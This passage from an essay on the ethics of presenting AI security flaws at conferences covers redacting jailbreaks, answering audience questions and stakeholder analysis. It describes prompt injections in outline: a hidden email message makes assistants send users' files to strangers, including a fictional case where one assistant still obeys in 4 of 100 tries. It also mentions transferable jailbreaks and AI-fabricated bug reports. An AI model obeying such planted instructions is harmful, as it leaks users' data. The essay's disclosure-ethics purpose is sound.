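None of these measurements separates flaws presented at conferences from other flaws, so they can't show whether a talk leads to earlier attacks. They support quick patching whatever the speaker does, but they aren't evidence for or against redaction.

### Why AI products may differ

Most of these tests began with a fix or the program's source code, and someone attacking a hosted assistant has neither. If the vendor of the email assistant changes its model or filter, it does so on its own servers, where outsiders can't compare the old and new versions. Once the change protects every user, the researcher's original message no longer works for an attacker, although a reworded one may.

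Before the vendor fixes a prompt injection flaw, its details may help an attacker more than the details of an ordinary software flaw would. Anyone can copy the text of a hidden message, and an attacker without it has to guess how the assistant will react. But he can test his guesses on the live product with only an account. Redaction therefore seems most useful for an unfixed flaw in a hosted product, where it could delay attackers until the vendor fixes it. This judgement is based on how the products work, since none of the tests covers prompt injection.

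Some AI products, including browsers and coding assistants, are ordinary software that users install. The Firefox and Windows results probably apply directly to their conventional flaws, so a speaker who waits for the patch and then withholds the details gives her audience very little extra protection.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because their users may stay exposed indefinitely, so delaying attackers by days or weeks makes no real difference. Withholding a jailbreak for such a model protects people only if it stops some attackers permanently, which is more plausible for unskilled attackers than for determined ones.

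People may also adapt a published jailbreak to other models, which is a reason to leave out the wording even after one vendor has blocked it. The best evidence is still a test by Zou and colleagues, in which strings that jailbroke small open models also worked unchanged on commercial chatbots, though far more often on OpenAI's than on Claude. But the models were from 2023 and a program wrote the strings, so the test doesn't show how well people can rework an idea they hear in a talk. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says only that AI failures "may be transferable between models and systems".

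The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai got past the safeguards of two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. If testers can find hundreds, a speaker who withholds one protects the models less than she might hope. But withholding it could still slow unskilled audience members, who probably couldn't find a jailbreak themselves and would need only one.

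Researchers could measure how much redaction slows attackers by giving one group the full version of a talk and another the redacted version, then timing how long each group takes to attack a test copy of the product. The researcher with the email assistant could try a rough version of this herself before submitting her slides. She could give the redacted deck to an AI model, ask it to rebuild the attack against her own test account, and see how far it gets in an afternoon. She would learn little from a refusal, because an attacker could use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. She should first check that the vendor's terms allow the test.

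## Ethical questions from the audience, and how speakers prepare for them

Before the researcher with the email assistant goes on stage, she decides when to speak and what to leave out. Anyone in the audience, including the vendor's employees, can then ask her to justify those decisions.

Few audience questions about ethics are documented. Accounts of talks on AI flaws mostly describe the attacks and leave out the questions, and videos of Las Vegas talks often appear late or not at all. The Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany, publishes much faster, and its 59-minute recording of Rehberger's *Agentic ProbLLMs* went online on the day of the talk in December 2025. But nobody seems to have compiled what audiences ask, so speakers have to guess the likely questions from disputes over earlier findings and from what other speakers explain unprompted.

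Published guidance for speakers offers little help with ethical questions. BSidesLV pairs first-time speakers with mentors, who spend four months helping them with talking points, slides and delivery, but its *Security BSides Las Vegas 2026 Call For Papers* (2026) doesn't mention ethical questions. *How to Write a CFP That Actually Gets Read*, the security firm Bishop Fox's advice on conference submissions, mentions questions only in a warning not to rely on them to fill the time.

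### Reasoning before the talk

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known ethical guidance for computer security research. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to biomedical and behavioral research on human subjects, and adds a fourth about law and the public interest. It is meant for academic, company and independent researchers, so it covers most conference speakers. The last column of the table applies it to the email assistant.

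| Principle | Meaning | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and consider those whom the research affects without their taking part | Tell office workers enough to decide whether to keep using the assistant |
| Beneficence | Reduce probable harms and increase probable benefits | Leave out details that help attackers more than users |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Don't warn only the vendor's largest customers |
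| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for one's actions | Publish the dates and test results |

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a case in which these principles conflict. Researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can patch the implant, but new patients are still receiving it. The case assumes that no attacker will ever use the flaw, even if everyone knows about it, and that publishing it would teach other researchers nothing. The researchers can't tell only doctors, because the news would leak, so they must tell everyone or nobody.

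Someone who reasons from consequences would tell nobody, because patients who heard about the flaw might refuse the implant or have it removed, and lose ten years of life to avoid an attack that would never come. Those who kept it might live in fear of that attack. Someone who reasons from duties would tell everyone, because patients have a right to informed consent, even if most of them would rather not know.

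Kohno and colleagues made the case artificial so that each way of reasoning would give a clear answer. In a real disclosure, nobody knows how likely an attack is, and there are more than two options. But a similar disagreement would arise if the vendor of the email assistant refused to fix it and the office workers had no say in which software they used. A talk would do them little good and might help attackers, yet they have a strong claim to know that strangers can read their mail. A redacted talk partly meets both concerns.

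The distinction helps a speaker understand what a questioner is objecting to. Someone who says the talk put people at risk is reasoning from consequences, so replying that users had a right to know doesn't answer the objection. The speaker needs to explain why she thinks the risk was small or worth taking.

Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing an outcome and then looking for a theory that justifies it, which must be tempting for a speaker whose talk has already been accepted. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, describe similar pressures on academics, who have to publish, win tenure and meet the terms of their grants.

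One safeguard is to write the analysis down before deciding. Kohno and colleagues suggest listing the stakeholders, meaning everyone the decision could affect, and what each has at stake. For each option, the researcher records the benefits and harms to each stakeholder and the rights it would respect or violate. She does this twice, once assuming attackers turn up and once assuming they don't.

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a starting list of stakeholders for the ethics analysis that USENIX Security requires. The list includes people directly involved in the research, such as the software's maintainers and the researchers themselves, and people it may affect indirectly, such as users and other companies. Attackers belong on the list too. In a worked example about a tool that finds flaws in network software, Davis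 and colleagues point out that attackers could use the tool on other products.

*Respect for Law and Public Interest*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, offers a quicker check, in which the researcher asks whether she would be comfortable reading about her methods on the front page of her hometown newspaper. This is more useful for judging how she ran her experiments than for deciding when to publish, because a newspaper could make either waiting or speaking sound irresponsible.

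### Harm to users

An honest answer to "Did this help attackers?" usually concedes that it did, a little, because even a redacted talk reveals that the attack works. The speaker can then explain what users gained. If the vendor has protected all users, she can say when she last tried the attack and how many rewordings of it she tested. If it hasn't, she can say what she left out of the talk and which setting users should change immediately.

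A good questioner will reply that a short written notice would have told users the same thing without a demonstration. The speaker can answer that vendors have often dismissed flaws announced without evidence, but this answer works only if she tried the quieter route first. She can't count the benefit to her own career, because *The Menlo Report* weighs risks to individuals against benefits to society, not to the researcher. The hardest follow-up question is whether she would have spoken that month without the conference. Her best evidence would be having reported the flaw well before the call for papers closed.

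A speaker can easily answer "Were real users or their data touched?" if she used her own accounts and dummy files. At the 2023 Chaos Communication Congress, Rehberger showed ChatGPT reading a web page and then making private code repositories public. The repositories were his own, according to an automatic transcript from C3Subtitles (2024). A questioner might still ask whether anyone else could have triggered the attack. A hidden message on a public web page can reach a stranger's assistant, so the speaker should know who could open the page and when she took it down.

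Testers sometimes see what looks like a stranger's data by accident. In *URGENT*, a report on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, Uzonyi (2026) describes ChatGPT giving him what appeared to be another person's medical information during ordinary use. He refers to the information only by category, such as diagnostic records, and recommends permanently leaving out the name, date of birth and other identifying details, whatever OpenAI later allows him to publish.

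The audience could fairly ask a speaker what data she kept. *The Menlo Report* recommends destroying risky data after a reasonable period, but a researcher who deletes everything can't defend herself if the vendor denies the incident. She could keep the minimum, encrypt it, and tell the audience when she will delete it.

### Questions about vendors

A speaker who names a vendor that hasn't fixed the flaw can say that users can't protect themselves if they don't know which product is affected. The obvious objection is that attackers now know which product to try. She can reply that she gave the vendor a deadline and several reminders, if she can document them. Her case is much weaker if she sent only one message to a general support address.

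Kohno and colleagues use a series of cases to examine how much a vendor's conduct should affect disclosure. In the simplest, the researchers should clearly tell the manufacturer before the public. In another, they know that the company would ignore the flaw and sue to block publication. Telling it privately would then do users the most harm, because they would get neither a patch nor a warning. A third company would also sue but would start on a patch at once, so telling it first would protect users but expose the researchers to a lawsuit. Speakers rarely know in advance how a company will respond, but its record with earlier reports is some evidence.

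Naming vendors looks less like punishment when the speaker also credits those that acted. In his 2023 talk, Rehberger thanked the maker of an email plugin for fixing a flaw within 24 hours, and he described Microsoft's fix alongside his attack on its chatbot. Vendors may also patch a flaw without saying so, which is another reason to retest shortly before speaking. The abstract of Rehberger's 2025 talk lists "quiet patching" among vendors' responses.

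When someone asks whether other vendors with the same flaw were told, the best answer is a list of the vendors notified and the dates. But a questioner can always name a product the speaker didn't test. Rehberger's project found recurring weaknesses across several vendors' coding assistants, so products he never examined probably have them too. The speaker can admit that her list is incomplete and invite other vendors to contact her for the details.

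Speakers from firms such as Zenity face an awkward question when someone asks whether they sell the remedy. A speaker with something to sell should say so before anyone asks and recommend at least one free step. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a commercial interest can also affect which products a firm attacks and how alarming it makes the results sound. Confirmation from someone with no stake in the product helps more. Kohno and colleagues encourage researchers to disclose any interest in the outcome, which would include an independent researcher's bounty or hopes of a job.

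### Whether the flaw is real

In August 2025, Agostino Panico gave a talk at DEF CON about eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. The dispute that followed was about whether AI had invented the findings, although the talk was not about an AI product. InfoconDB's *Jailbreaking the Hivemind* (2025), an entry in a conference talk database, lists a 45-minute session on finding and exploiting eBPF flaws. Panico had also reported 11 flaws to a private mailing list for Linux distributors, claiming his exploits worked 52% to 95% of the time.

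Solar Designer (2025), in *Linux kernel*, a post to a public security mailing list, responded to news that the kernel's maintainers had found no security issues in the reports and had developed no fix. Alexander Peslyak, who founded the security project Openwall and writes as Solar Designer, suspected that the research didn't exist or that AI had generated it. Two of the four flaws that Panico called critical scored below Panico's own threshold for that label, and the public repository for his promised research tool held only three files, none of them working code.

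That doesn't prove AI wrote the reports, since a careless person could make the same mistakes. Peslyak didn't know whether Panico had meant to deceive anyone or had run out of time. The maintainers' verdict also doesn't rule out that some of the bugs are real but harmless. The Stack (2025) reports that since about 2022, Linux has by default kept ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, so even a real bug there may not help an attacker. Panico didn't reply to The Stack, but a source at DEF CON said he had promised to release code consistent with the talk.

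The slides looked sensible, and an anonymous industry source told The Stack that reviewers don't usually check proposals closely enough to catch this sort of problem. Other talks raised suspicions too. Thinkst (2025), a security company that reviews conference research, noted online discussion of several accepted DEF CON talks that may have been AI-generated.

Estimates of how common such reports are vary widely. Peslyak counted two or three time-wasting AI reports among the 59 sent to Openwall's private list that year, while curl's founder estimated that they made up about 20% of submissions to its bug bounty. A well-known programme that pays for reports probably attracts more time-wasting ones.

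Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode told The Stack that the reliable remedy is to require working code and steps that others can repeat. A speaker who withholds an attack can still meet that standard through a named independent tester. Bishop Fox also advises speakers to confirm that a flaw exists before submitting a talk, and says submissions often fail this test.

AI products add another difficulty because a model can make up, or hallucinate, the evidence for a real flaw. Uzonyi calls this the "Hallucination Triaging Dilemma". Bugcrowd's records show that a reviewer first closed his report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it, gave it the highest priority, paid him $2,000 and said it had fixed the underlying issue.

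Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the medical information was authentic and belonged to another user, but later in the document he writes that OpenAI did not confirm this. The later statement is more reliable because it matches the message he reproduces from OpenAI, in which the company says only that the output "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The payment and the fix show that something was wrong with ChatGPT, but not that a patient's records leaked. The supposed leak of other users' conversations in 2025 also combined a real bug with an invented document.

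Uzonyi argues that detailed, consistent personal data is a sign that a leak is real. This is weak evidence, since language models are good at making up consistent details. His recommendation that vendors compare the text with their own records before closing a report is much stronger. An outsider can't make that comparison. He suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in stored computations shared between users and a file search that went beyond one user's files, but says he tested neither.

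A researcher can test for a leak herself by putting a document containing a long random phrase in one test account and looking for the phrase from another. If the phrase appears, the model can't plausibly have guessed it. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the leak may happen only in rare conditions. She shouldn't look up a patient to check whether a medical record is real, because that would further invade the patient's privacy.

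On stage, a speaker could say that an AI assistant displayed what looked like a patient's record, that the vendor fixed a bug, and that nobody has publicly confirmed the record was real. Someone may object that this is too little to justify a talk, and they may be right if the audience can't act on the warning. But a talk about how to tell leaked records from ones the AI made up wouldn't depend on whether this record was real.

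### An invented talk

In this fictional example, Alder and Birch are companies that sell email assistants. A researcher finds that a message hidden in an email can make either assistant send the user's files to a stranger. Alder fixes its product, but Birch never replies. She is due to speak at a conference on 10 June 2027, and before writing her slides she lists who would gain and who would lose from each choice about disclosure.

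| Choice | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel until Birch fixes the flaw | Birch; attackers who already know the method | Birch's customers, who stay exposed without knowing it |
| Speak without naming either company | Birch | Both companies' customers, who can't tell whether they are at risk; rival companies that people wrongly suspect |
| Name both and withhold the hidden message | Birch's customers who hear the warning; Alder, which gets credit for its fix | Birch; its customers who don't hear the warning, now that attackers know where to look |
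| Name both and show the message | Unskilled attackers; security teams that want to test other assistants | Birch's customers, especially those who don't hear the warning |

She decides to name both companies and withhold the message. Birch's customers can protect themselves by cutting off the assistant's access to their files, and they have a right to make that choice. Her decision doesn't help customers who never hear about the talk, so she publishes a plain-language notice the same day and sends it to reporters and industry groups. She considers warning Birch's ten largest customers privately a month earlier, but decides against it because that would leave smaller customers exposed and the news would probably leak.

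Her timeline slide answers several questions before anyone asks them.

| Date in 2027 | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She reports the flaw and sets a deadline of 30 May | She sends the same report and deadline |
| 3 March | Alder confirms the flaw | She gets an automatic reply |
| 15 March | | She writes to the head of security |
| 12 April | Alder makes the assistant ask before sending files, and pays her $3,000 | |
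| 20 April | | An outside coordinator tries to reach Birch |
| 30 May | | The deadline expires, and she tells Birch that she will name it |
| 8 June | No files sent in 100 attempts | Files sent in 31 of 100 attempts |
| 10 June | Talk | Talk |

The slide includes Alder's payment because someone could suggest that she went easy on Alder in return. The test results on the slide are the best reply. They date from two days before the talk, so she isn't relying on what Alder told her in April. In four of the 100 attempts, Alder's assistant still obeyed the hidden message and tried to send a file, but the user had to approve the transfer first. She says this on stage and describes Alder's change as a mitigation, not a complete fix.

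She removes the hidden message, its position in the email and the list of rewordings she tried. Her video shows the file leaving the mailbox, with a solid block over the email's text. An independent tester has repeated the attack on both products and agreed to let her name him. She promises to publish the full report when Birch fixes the flaw or on 8 September, whichever comes first, giving Birch up to 90 more days.

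Somebody will probably ask where in the email the message goes, so she prepares a refusal: "I won't answer that while Birch's customers are exposed. The answer will be in the report, by 8 September at the latest. Until then, turning off file access stops the attack." The refusal includes a reason, a date and a way for customers to protect themselves in the meantime.

The questioner may then start guessing whether it's in the subject line or the attachment. She should decline to answer any guess, even a wrong one, because each denial narrows the search. A colleague can practise this with her by playing a persistent attacker, then an angry Birch employee.

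Speakers bound by a vendor's confidentiality terms need a different way to decline questions. When Uzonyi wrote his account, OpenAI had authorised him to say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". A speaker under such terms can repeat the permitted statement and, if the terms allow it, add that the vendor restricts what she may say. She shouldn't imply that she has chosen to keep quiet.

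The speaker won't have a prepared answer to every question. If someone asks whether a third company's assistant has the same flaw and she hasn't tested it, she should say she doesn't know. If the questioner works there, she can offer to send the details through the company's official security contact after the talk. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to prepare a list of people to notify if their work causes harm, and to consider involving their institution's media staff. She would need both the list and the media staff if someone used her method against Birch's customers that evening.
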